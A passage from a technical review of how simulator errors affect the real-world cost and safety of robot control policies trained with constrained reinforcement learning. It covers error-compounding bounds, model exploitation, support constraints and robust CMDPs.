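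However, L describes the real cost-to-go, which is unknown before deployment and can be huge near a fall. Both bounds also require an estimate of the simulator's error at every state the policy visits in simulation, but recordings from the real machine show the error only at states that some earlier policy visited.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound for that situation. The bound adds the average error on the recorded data to a term for how much the new policy's actions differ from those of the policy that collected the data. Both terms grow with the square of the effective horizon. The bound measures differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. At γ = 0.99, the policy term alone exceeds the largest possible cost return once the divergence passes 0.0000125, so the guarantee is useful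 only for policies almost identical to the old one. The survey gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

The survey also describes a bound in which the coefficient on the model error grows only linearly with the effective horizon. This bound requires fitting the model so that whole simulated runs visit the same states, actions and next states as real runs, instead of fitting each transition separately. The mismatch between whole runs already includes the drift that builds up along them, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that making it as small as the per-transition error takes more data. Their conclusion in the survey that this approach solves the compounding problem therefore seems too strong. The term for a change of policy remains quadratic.

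### How feedback can damp the error

None of these bounds considers whether the robot pushes back when a disturbance moves it off course. For a machine with continuous states, such as angles and speeds, one can follow the displacement directly. The previous section split it into an old part, which the dynamics carry forward, and a new error. Let ε be the largest new error at any step. Let K be the largest factor by which one step of the closed loop, meaning the machine and policy together, can stretch the distance between two states. If eₜ is the displacement after t steps, then

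eₜ₊₁ ≤ K eₜ + ε.

If the error starts at zero, this gives eₜ ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹), which equals ε(Kᵗ − 1)/(K − 1), or εt when K = 1.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for random dynamics, using Wasserstein distance. They also show that K can come from either the real or the simulated dynamics, whichever gives the smaller value. This is useful before deployment because one can at least study K in the simulator, though estimating the one-step error, ε, still requires knowledge of the real machine.

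Their theorem compares two runs that follow the same fixed list of actions, so nothing corrects a displacement. For a policy that reacts to the state, K has to describe the closed loop, and the difference can be enormous. Take a machine with a single number, x, as its state. In reality the next state is 1.1x + a + 0.01, where a is the action, and the simulator leaves out the 0.01:

| How the controller chooses a | K | Displacement after 50 steps | Displacement after 100 steps |
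|---|---|---|---|
| Replays a fixed list of actions | 1.1 | 11.6 | 1,378 |
| Adds a correction of −0.1x | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Adds a correction of −0.2x | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The simulator makes the same error of 0.01 at every step in all three cases. Without feedback, the displacement grows exponentially. With the stronger correction, it never exceeds ε/(1−K) = 0.1. But too large a correction also makes the displacement grow. A correction of −2.3x would overshoot so far that each step left the displacement 1.2 times as large, on the opposite side of zero.

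Asadi and colleagues turn the displacement into a bound on reward, and the same steps work for cost. If the cost changes by at most L′ per unit of distance, the difference in cost return is at most

γL′ε / [(1−γ)(1−γK)],

as long as γK is below 1. At K = 1 the effective horizon is squared again. At K = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the second factor, 1/(1−γK), is about 9 instead of 100, and it stays below 10 even as γ approaches 1. The growth with the effective horizon is then linear instead of quadratic.

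*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same form for policies that choose their actions partly at random. Its K depends on both the policy and the model, so it cannot be determined from the machine alone. Two policies with equal simulated cost can differ greatly in how far the same error displaces their trajectories.

A bound on displacement can also give a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. In the last row of the table, the real machine always stays within 0.1 of its simulated path. If every state within 0.1 of that path has zero cost, the real machine incurs no cost. This holds even when the cost function jumps at a threshold, provided the simulated path stays more than 0.1 away from the threshold.

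Real robots rarely have a single K below 1 that holds for all states and directions. A policy may correct a small lean but not a large one, in which case K is below 1 only near the normal gait. A foot that lands slightly early can abruptly enlarge small differences, even if the rest of the stride shrinks them. The policy may also leave errors in some directions uncorrected. For example, a robot that follows speed commands without measuring its position can stay upright while its position error keeps growing, as in the row with K = 1. This error is dangerous near a staircase, though harmless in an open field.

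### The same growth in imitation learning

A closely related problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. No simulator is involved, but the program sometimes chooses the wrong action, which takes it to states that the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, giving an error bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

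Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Its extra cost over T steps can then be as high as T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this with a short calculation. The probability of making the first mistake at step t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a program that never recovers from it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. Summing over t gives the same curve as the Lobel–Parr bound for undiscounted tasks, shifted by one step because a wrong action can incur a cost immediately. The curve is quadratic at first and later becomes linear.

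According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions. This applies to simple copying and also to algorithms that interact with the world while they learn.

One such assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers an expert who could take over after any single wrong action and finish the task at an extra cost of at most u. If the program errs with probability ε in the states it visits itself, its total extra cost over a task of T steps is at most uTε. When the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u does not depend on T, and the bound grows linearly with T. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

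The simulator problem has the same structure, with a wrong transition in place of a wrong action. Here u corresponds to the largest difference in real cost-to-go between the robot's possible next states. The main difference is that the simulator-trained policy has to recover, rather than the expert as in imitation learning, and often from a state that was rare in training.

### Policies that work out which world they are in

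Besides correcting its position, a policy with memory can compare how the machine has responded so far with what different simulators would predict, and adapt. For example, if the first few steps show that the floor is slippery, the policy can make the machine walk more carefully from then on.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses this idea for a policy trained across M simulators, one of which matches reality exactly. The policy is trained without information about which one matches, and it maximises average reward over all of them. Its loss is how much less reward it gets in reality over H steps than the best policy for the real dynamics would.

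How fast the loss grows with the length of the task, H, depends on how easy the simulators are to tell apart. If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, the policy can go there, rule out the wrong simulators, and then act as well as possible. The loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of H, since most of it comes from the time spent identifying the right simulator. If some simulators are nearly identical, the policy may never identify the right one, and the bound on the loss grows roughly with √H. Quadrupling H roughly doubles this bound, so the bound on the loss per step keeps falling. For suitably difficult sets of simulators, no policy can do better than √H growth.

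These results require a policy with memory. A policy that uses only the current state cannot identify the dynamics, and in the worst case it loses a fixed amount at every step. Chen and colleagues bound the trained policy's loss without analyzing how that policy behaves. They construct a simple policy that explores and then exploits what it has found, with a loss of at most some amount B in every simulator. The trained policy has the lowest average loss across the M simulators, so its average loss is also at most B, and its loss in any one simulator is at most M × B.

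The √H bound has large constants. Ignoring logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant, it is D√(M³H), where D is the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. If D and M are both 10, the bound is smaller than H, the largest possible loss, only for tasks longer than 100,000 steps, which is more than half an hour of walking at 50 steps a second.

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, study machines with linear dynamics, random noise and sensors that reveal only part of the state. Their policy minimises its worst loss over all the simulators instead of its average loss. Its loss also grows roughly with √H, multiplied by the square root of a measure of the simulator set's complexity. They prove that √H growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In a stable system the influence of old observations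 fades, so the policy needs only a short recent history for accurate predictions.

Both results depend on conditions that a robot may not meet. Chen and colleagues assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, and show that the loss can otherwise grow in proportion to H. A fall the robot cannot get up from breaks this assumption, and the action that reveals a slippery floor may cause such a fall and end the run. Hu and colleagues assume that the real machine settles down when nobody controls it, but a two-legged robot topples.

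The most important assumption in both papers is that reality is one of the simulators. When there are infinitely many simulators, Chen and colleagues also require a reasonable chance of drawing one close to reality. Hu and colleagues object that this rarely holds when parameters vary continuously. For example, if "close" means falling in a given tenth of the range for each of ten parameters, the chance is one in ten billion.

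If none of the simulators matches reality, the policy can at best settle on the nearest one, and the remaining error compounds as before. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that the simulation lemma also applies to policies with memory, so δ becomes the distance from reality to that nearest simulator. For example, a policy with memory can detect that a floor is slippery, but if the floor is more slippery than any in training, as in the test by Dai and colleagues, the policy has not learned how to walk on it.

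Neither paper includes a cost limit. Each measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible performance on a single objective, and a policy with a small shortfall in reward can still have a cost return well above the limit. The steps spent identifying the dynamics also count towards the real cost. A policy that tests the floor by pushing hard against it incurs that cost on the real machine, before the push is known to be safe.

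## Why does training in a simulator steer the policy towards the simulator's mistakes?

The bounds in the previous section hold for any policy, including one picked at random. But training compares many policies by their simulated reward and cost, and keeps those that score best. Some of these score well because they are good, and others only because they take advantage of the simulator's errors, which is called model exploitation.

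The exact formula for the cost gap averages the simulator's errors over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, and training determines which ones it visits. In the earlier example, the simulator makes slipping too likely on grass and not likely enough on tiles. Suppose the real cost return is 4 on either surface, while the simulated one is 5 on grass and 3 on tiles. Training for low simulated cost moves the robot onto the tiles, where the real cost return is still 4.

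### The best policy leaves no margin

A cost limit only matters if some policy that breaks it would earn more reward than any policy that meets it. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in that case, the best policy that meets the limit in the simulator has a simulated cost exactly equal to the limit.

Suppose the cost limit is 5, one policy has a cost return of 4 and a reward return of 10, and another has a cost return of 9 and a reward return of 20. Using the second policy in one run out of five and the first in the rest gives an average cost of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5 and an average reward of 12. This mixture meets the limit and has a higher average reward than the first policy, so the first policy was not the best. A single policy that randomises its actions can achieve the same averages, because any mixture of two occupancy measures is the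 occupancy measure of some policy.

The simulated cost return of the best policy therefore equals the limit, so if the simulator underestimates that cost even slightly, the policy exceeds the limit in the real environment. If the simulator were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate this policy's cost, the policy would have a 50% chance of being unsafe. In practice, training stops near the optimum and may accidentally leave a small margin below the limit.

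Underestimates can also come from the training algorithm, which often uses a neural network to estimate the cost-to-go. This estimate can be too low even when the simulator is perfect. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects this by adding a cost based on a memory of past hazards. Replacing that added cost with a constant worked less well, and raising the constant from 3 to 5 led to more violations, so a larger flat margin does not always make a policy safer.

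### How selection favours underestimated costs

Suppose training considers 20 policies, each with a real cost return of 6. The limit is 5, so all of them are unsafe. The simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the simulator has no overall bias.

A policy passes if its simulated cost is at most 5, which requires an error of −1 or lower. The probability of that is 16%. The probability that all 20 policies fail is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so at least one unsafe policy passes with probability 97%. More candidates make the problem worse:

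| Policies considered | Probability that at least one passes | Average of the lowest simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 58% | 4.8 | 6 |
| 20 | 97% | 4.1 | 6 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 3.5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.8 | 6 |

A more accurate simulator helps, but searching more policies can cancel the benefit. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 cuts the probability for 20 policies from 97% to 37%. With 200 policies, it rises to 99%.

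Having safe policies among the candidates may not help either. Suppose ten of the 20 have a real cost of 4, and the other ten have a real cost of 6 but earn more reward, as faster and riskier behaviour often does. Training picks the policy with the highest reward among those that pass. There is an 82% chance that at least one unsafe policy passes, and training then picks an unsafe policy even though most of the safe ones passed too.

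Real training differs from this example in two ways. The simulator makes mostly the same errors on similar policies, so a thousand small variations on one gait count as far fewer than a thousand independent candidates. But training also repeatedly changes the policy in whatever direction improves the simulated score, rather than sampling policies at random, and this can lead it straight to a large error.

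Economists and management researchers call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as a form of regression to the mean, and avoids it in evaluation by scoring the chosen policy on data not used to choose it. More runs in the same simulator would not avoid it, because they would repeat the same errors.

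### Two formal treatments

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this effect simulation optimisation bias. They draw n simulators at random from a distribution of physical parameters and train a policy to maximise the average return across them. The bias is the expected value of this maximum, minus the highest average return that any policy can achieve over the whole distribution.

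The bias is never negative. Let π* be the policy that is truly best over the whole distribution of simulators. In any draw of n simulators, the top score is at least as high as the score of π*. Averaged over many draws, the score of π* equals its true value, so the average top score is at least that high. For costs, the inequality is reversed, so the lowest simulated cost is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost.

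Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected top score falls or stays the same as n grows. A policy that exploits one simulator's error gains less when that simulator is one of many. However, using many simulators protects only against errors that differ between them. Muratore and colleagues treat reality as another draw from the same distribution, so their analysis does not cover a mistake that all the simulators share.

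Policies that had each trained in a single simulator, and solved their task there, failed on hardware in all but two trials at balancing a ball on a plate and in every trial at balancing a pole on a cart. A 2010 hypothesis from Koos and colleagues would explain such results. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), they proposed that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that are simulated poorly.

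*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B in the simulator but lower in reality. It proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable for problems with finitely many states and actions. If a policy can vary continuously, the simulator is exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies correctly or all policies score the same, either in the simulator or in reality.

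The proof considers small changes to a policy. Wherever the direction of change that raises the simulated return fastest differs from the one that raises the real return fastest, some change improves the simulated return and worsens the real one. If the directions agree everywhere, the two returns rank policies identically. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are allowed, so better optimisation does not remove the problem.

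The theorem is about reward, but the argument also applies to cost because the cost return has the same mathematical form. The theorem does not show that training will find an incorrectly ranked pair, or that the mistake will be large enough to break a limit. The same paper uses the Lobel–Parr bound to cap the size of the mistake. With γ = 0.99 and a one-step error of 0.0015, as in the slip example, the simulator and the real system can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than 12.9. This bound is too loose to rule out breaking a cost limit of 5.

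### Policies that never fell until they left the simulator

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), the most detailed case study, examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, from the last 32 states and commands. A policy can train entirely on these predictions, in what Singh calls imagined episodes.

The model's developers released one recording with their code, 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground in which the robot never falls. Singh rebuilt the network, checked that it matched the released code exactly, trained three simulators on the recording, and trained a policy inside each one. He had no robot, so he tested the policies in a physics model he built by hand. The developers' walking policy fell in only one of 80 episodes in that model.

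All three of Singh's policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model, though they had fallen in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes in the simulators. Their imagined returns were between 3.8 and 5.1. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator had an imagined return of 2.1, but it fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. The policies with the highest imagined returns therefore did worst in the physics model, although the returns are only roughly comparable because the policies trained in different simulators.

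Singh found several reasons for the failures:

- **No examples of falling.** The part of the network that predicts falls had nothing to learn from. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history leading up to a fall in the physics model, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.
- **Distance from the data.** The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy. For the policy trained in the released simulator, the ratio was 1.9.
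- **Few recorded commands.** Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates used to train the policies were close to any in the recording.

Singh describes this as model exploitation, but ordinary inaccuracy probably also contributed. The developers' policy, which walks in the physics model, followed its commands poorly in every simulator that Singh trained from scratch. Training in such a simulator may fail to reward good walking even if the policy exploits no errors.

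Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, provide cleaner evidence because they kept the simulator fixed and varied only how strongly training discouraged the policy from relying on uncertain predictions. With weak discouragement, policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but often collided with things or failed to walk outside it. With moderate discouragement, they walked. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for a policy to learn to walk, but the weakly discouraged policies learned to exploit its mistakes instead.

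Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from a real ANYmal D, and the robot walked when controlled by that policy. The recordings again contained no falls. Li and colleagues attribute the result partly to training that kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The lack of falls in the data seems to matter most when a policy is free to depart from that behaviour.

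Singh's audit covers one robot and one gait, with short training runs on a laptop. The recording came from a different physics model than the hand-built one, and Singh tested nothing on hardware. The exact failure rates may not apply to other systems.

### Why one-step accuracy misjudged the simulators

Engineers commonly check a learned simulator by giving it a recorded state and comparing its next prediction with what happened. Singh found that this check favoured simulators that were less accurate over many steps. Simulators trained to predict from recorded states had 10% less error one step ahead than those trained on their own predictions, but twice as much after 100 steps and five times as much after 368.

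During policy training, the simulator predicts each state from its own previous prediction, not from a true state as in a one-step check, so its accuracy over many steps depends on whether it shrinks or enlarges its existing errors. Simulators trained to predict only one step ahead enlarged these errors, while those trained over eight or more steps of their own predictions shrank them. Across 57 simulators, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error after 100 steps.

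A simulator that predicts accurately over many steps can still mislead a policy, because its accuracy is tested on recorded commands, while the policy tries new ones during training. One simulator, trained on 6 million transitions from the hand-built physics model, predicted that model more accurately than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the developers' walking policy in both simulators, the policy fell in 39% of episodes in the more accurate one and never in the released one.

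Singh then made 18 slightly modified copies of the released simulator by training it further on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps, but 13 of them, including the three with the lowest one-step error, produced policies that failed to walk. This shows that short-range accuracy is not enough to ensure a policy that walks, but Singh's main statistical tests did not establish which measure of accuracy would be better.

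### Why disagreement ranked errors well but understated them

If a simulator could estimate where it is likely to be wrong, training could avoid those places. The version of the Robotic World Model by Li and colleagues has five output networks, called heads, that each predict the next state. The standard deviation of the five predictions measures how much they differ and serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

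Singh compared this estimate with the actual error in 100-step predictions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.90, so the heads tended to disagree more where the error was larger. Part of this correlation arises because both the disagreement and the error tend to grow during a run. At the same step of the same run, the correlation was still 0.42.

The estimated uncertainty was far too small. If it were well calibrated, about 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. The released simulator may have been trained on these episodes, so the result could be worse on new data.

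The five heads share 89% of their parameters. If the shared part of the network makes an error, all five predictions can be wrong in the same way and still agree. The released code also averages the five predictions at each step and feeds the average back to every head. Because the heads start each step from the same state, their disagreement reflects only the latest step, while the actual error also includes errors from earlier steps. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

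The ensemble's disagreement underestimated the error even one step ahead, before errors could accumulate. To cover 68% of outcomes, it had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. A fixed multiplier can't correct both, which matters for methods that turn disagreement into a training penalty. Singh (2026) reports the same problem in every ensemble he measured for *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, but he trained no policies, so the study doesn't show how much harm the underestimate does.

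### Restricting the policy to familiar actions

Another approach is to limit what training may choose, without estimating the simulator's errors. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) first prove that unconstrained training can produce a policy that the real robot cannot carry out. In their five-state example, the simulator's shortest path to the goal goes through a state from which the real robot cannot continue. The best policy in the simulator takes that path, so the real robot gets stuck. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

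Their method, SCORE, first trains a base policy on 90 to 170 demonstrations per task, recorded while a person controlled the robot remotely. The base policy is a neural network that turns the current observation and some random noise into an action. Different noise produces different actions, all resembling the demonstrations. SCORE then freezes this network and trains a second policy in the simulator to choose the noise. This second stage can make the base policy's better actions more frequent, but it can't add actions outside the base policy's support, which is the set of actions it can produce.

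A more common approach penalises the new policy for differing from the base policy, but this also preserves the base policy's flaws. If the base policy takes a slow route 90% of the time and a fast one 10% of the time, a policy that stays close to it must still take the slow route most of the time. A support constraint lets the new policy take the fast route every time.

Yu and colleagues tested these methods on eight tasks with a robot arm and a four-fingered hand, such as picking up a credit card and screwing in a light bulb:

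| Method | Average success in simulation | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained training | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for differing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE, choosing the noise only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE, with small corrections as well | 76.2% | 89.9% |

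The simulated tests used harder and more varied conditions, so the two columns are not directly comparable, and the changes within each column are more informative. Unconstrained training raised the success rate by 60 percentage points in simulation but lowered it by 20 points on the real robot. On the light bulb task, the resulting policy succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs but only three of eight real ones, because it twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table.

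SCORE's results are strong, although each task had only 8 to 24 real trials. The best version also relaxes the constraint slightly, because its small corrections can produce actions outside the base policy's support.

### What a support constraint gives up

SCORE can't discover a useful action that the base policy never produces. When Yu and colleagues adapted a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, success rose from 22% to 67%, because the base policy already pinched the neck of a bottle occasionally. The same training failed with a cup-grasping policy, which never used that pinch.

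A broader set of demonstrations helps, even if some are clumsy. In a cube-picking task, adding 40 recordings in which the person missed or dropped the cube and tried again raised SCORE's success rate from 40% to 100%. Adding 40 more recordings of perfect grasps instead did not have this effect.

The method guarantees that the trained policy is at least as good in reality as any other policy within the support, but only under two strong assumptions. One is that the simulator correctly ranks all policies that are possible in reality. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that an imperfect simulator will rarely do so, even if the support constraint removes its worst mistakes.

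The other assumption is that recombining the base policy's actions never leads to a situation that reality does not allow. This can fail because a support constraint limits each action separately, not whole sequences. A demonstrator might occasionally move the arm quickly, but never ten times in a row. A trained policy could choose the fast action every time and build up a speed that appears nowhere in the recordings. The definition of support can also be too loose. If a base policy's actions follow a normal distribution, every action, however extreme, has some probability, so the constraint formally excludes nothing.

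The largest gap when applying a cost limit is that familiar actions can be unsafe. Yu and colleagues measured success and speed but set no cost limit. The recordings of dropped cubes that helped SCORE recover from mistakes also put dropping the cube within its support. If the simulator underestimates the cost of a risky action in the demonstrations, training can still make that action more frequent.

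## Does planning for the worst plausible dynamics keep the real cost within its limit?

A support constraint keeps a policy close to familiar actions, but it puts no ceiling on their real cost. Robust planning does. Instead of relying on one simulator, the engineer chooses an uncertainty set, 𝒫, containing all the dynamics that might turn out to be real. A policy is acceptable only if its cost return stays within the limit under every one of them. A CMDP with this stricter constraint is a robust CMDP:

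maximise min over p in 𝒫 of R(π, p), subject to max over p in 𝒫 of C(π, p) ≤ d.

If the real dynamics belong to 𝒫, the real cost return is no higher than the largest cost return under any dynamics in 𝒫, which is at most d. However, the simulator alone cannot show whether the real dynamics belong to 𝒫, because 𝒫 is an assumption about how wrong the simulator is.

The set of plausible dynamics often includes, for each state and action, every next-state distribution within some distance ρ of the simulator's. An imagined adversary who knows the policy then picks the dynamics in the set that maximize its cost. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair, so a large error at one pair never rules out a large error at another. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that without some such structure,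 even computing the worst-case cost of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

With a rectangular set, the worst-case cost-to-go V satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ over a of π(a|s) × [ c(s, a) + γ × max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ over s′ of P(s′) V(s′) ].

This is the ordinary equation for the cost-to-go with a maximum added. The adversary can take that maximum separately for each state-action pair because its choice for one pair doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Starting from V = 0, each application of the right-hand side multiplies the error by at most γ. If the set uses total variation distance, the adversary does best by moving up to ρ of the probability from the next states with the lowest cost-to-go to the one with the highest.

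### The slipping robot under an adversary

In the slip example, a robot that slips incurs a cost of 1 per step from then on, with γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 5. Consider a policy that never slips in the simulator, and an uncertainty set with a total variation radius of 0.0015. The adversary makes the robot slip with probability 0.0015 at each step, so

V = 0.99 × [0.0015 × 100 + 0.9985 × V], which gives V = 12.93.

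This policy has zero cost in simulation, but its worst-case cost is more than twice the limit. No other policy has a lower worst-case cost, because the adversary can make the robot slip with the same probability in any safe state, even if the robot stands still. The robust CMDP therefore has no solution. A policy can meet the limit of 5 only if the largest slip probability in the set is at most 0.00053.

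The Lobel–Parr bound for an error of 0.0015 is also 12.93. When the simulated policy already slips sometimes, the robust calculation is tighter than adding that bound to the simulated cost. With a simulated slip probability of 0.0005, the sum is 4.72 + 12.93 = 17.65, while the robust Bellman equation gives 16.53.

The choice of distance can make the plan far too cautious or make it miss a hazard entirely. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) use sets based on total variation, KL divergence and the chi-squared distance. A total variation set lets the adversary send the robot to any state. The other two distances are infinite for any distribution that gives some probability to a next state that is impossible in the simulator, so their sets exclude all such distributions. If the robot can't slip in the simulator, it can't slip under any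 distribution in these sets, and the same policy has a worst-case cost of 0 whatever the radius.

A KL set also gives little protection when the simulator assigns slipping a very low probability. A radius of 0.00127 is enough to raise the slip probability from 0.0005 to 0.002. If the simulated probability is instead one in a million, the same radius raises it only to about 0.00028, which gives a worst-case cost of 2.7. The policy then looks safe even if the real probability is 0.002. KL sets suit simulators that include every hazard but get the probabilities wrong. If the simulator leaves out some of the physics, the set needs to allow transitions that the simulator never produces.

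### When reward and cost have different worst cases

The dynamics that most reduce reward may differ from those that most raise cost. Suppose a walking robot's motors could be 10% weaker or 10% stronger than in the simulator. Weak motors would lower the reward by slowing the robot, while strong motors would raise the cost by driving its joints past their limits. A robust CMDP would combine the reward from the weak motors with the cost from the strong ones, although no real robot has both.

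The usual way of solving a CMDP, the Lagrangian method, trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. The weight λ rises while the policy exceeds the cost limit and falls while it stays below. In an ordinary CMDP, training with a fixed λ is a standard reinforcement learning problem with r − λc as its reward. A robust CMDP undermines this method because the reward and cost may come from different dynamics, in which case no single environment has this combined return.

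Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show that training can get stuck even when λ has the right value. Their example has only two possible dynamics, and both the objective and the constraint are costs. From a poor policy, a small change of action improves the objective under one of the dynamics and worsens the constraint under the other. The two effects cancel, so gradient-based training leaves the policy where it is, even though changing the action everywhere would improve it. The loss, measured in the combined objective, is at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)), or 18.6 at γ = 0.99.

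### The dispute over strong duality

Lagrangian methods also need a suitable Lagrange multiplier to exist. Strong duality means that the best reward within the limit equals the value obtained by choosing the multiplier optimally. Ordinary CMDPs have this property under mild conditions, but researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about robust CMDPs.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that strong duality holds if some policy meets the constraint with some margin. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a counterexample in which it fails. The two results are compatible because they apply to different kinds of policy. Zhang and colleagues let the robot draw one policy at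 random at the start of each run and follow it throughout. Ma and colleagues require a single policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

The counterexample has two states, A and B. Each step in A earns a reward of 1, and each step in B earns 1 towards a separate total that must reach a threshold. In A, one action always keeps the robot there, while the other keeps it there with an unknown probability p between 0.25 and 0.75 and otherwise moves it to B. From B, the robot always returns to A. The worst p for the reward is 0.25, because the robot leaves A more often, and the worst p for the constraint is 0.75.

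Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1. But no policy can reach that threshold, since the constraint total is at most 0.22 in the worst case. With a threshold of 0.1, their formulas give a much smaller gap. The best policy of the kind they allow earns a reward return of 1.727, and the Lagrangian value is 1.755.

Choosing a policy at random at the start of each run closes this gap. If the robot always stays in A in 55% of runs and always takes the other action in the remaining 45%, its worst-case constraint total is 0.1 and its worst-case reward is 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, a single policy could achieve the same averages by randomising at each step, but here the right probabilities depend on the unknown dynamics. A single policy cannot match both the mixture's constraint total at p = 0.75 and its reward at p = 0.25, because it must take the other action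 42% of the time for the first and 37% of the time for the second.

The mixture meets the limit only on average across runs, so the policy drawn for a particular run may have a worst-case cost well above it.

Ganguly and Ghosh agree with Ma and colleagues on duality, but they cite earlier work instead of giving a new counterexample. They also prove that policies based only on the current state can be worse than policies with memory, even with rectangular sets. A policy that remembers its cost so far can take more risk when that cost is low and less when it is high. In an ordinary CMDP, this memory gives no advantage.

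When a policy has memory, it matters when the adversary chooses the dynamics. A static adversary fixes them before the run, while a dynamic one can change them at every step in response to what has happened. For memoryless policies and rectangular sets, both adversaries cause the same worst-case cost. For policies with memory, Ganguly and Ghosh give an example that exactly meets the constraint against a static adversary but violates it against a dynamic one. A guarantee against a dynamic adversary also covers a static one, but under the dynamic adversary a policy gains little from testing the floor and adapting, since the floor can change as soon as the policy has identified it.

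Even where strong duality holds, finding the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier can be hard. Zhang and colleagues prove that no Bellman-style update can both converge to the robust combined return and let training improve the policy one state at a time. They solve a special case in which the uncertainty set lets the next state follow the simulator with probability 1−β and be any state with probability β, and there is a fail state that the robot can never leave and where it earns nothing. Robust training then amounts to ordinary training with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1−β).

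They tested this on a simulated racing car with constraints on driving slowly and on driving near the track's edge. Reducing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 or 0.90 helped the car meet its constraints when they altered its engine power, inertia, braking or steering. If a safety cost continues forever after a failure, the adversary also adds a fixed amount to the cost that no policy can avoid. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.0015, that amount is again 12.93.

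### Algorithms and their guarantees

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, avoid the Lagrangian with robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO). Each update first estimates the worst dynamics for reward and improves the policy under them, staying close to the current policy. It then estimates the worst dynamics for the constraint and moves the policy back until it at least approximately satisfies the constraint. Neural networks can represent both the policy and the dynamics, so the method also works with continuous states.

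The theory bounds how much the worst-case reward can fall and how badly the policy can violate the constraint after each update, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward rises or the constraint holds. The bound on violations grows at least as fast as the cube of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, keeping this bound below 1 requires a maximum KL divergence of less than 10⁻¹³ between successive policies, which is far too small for practical training.

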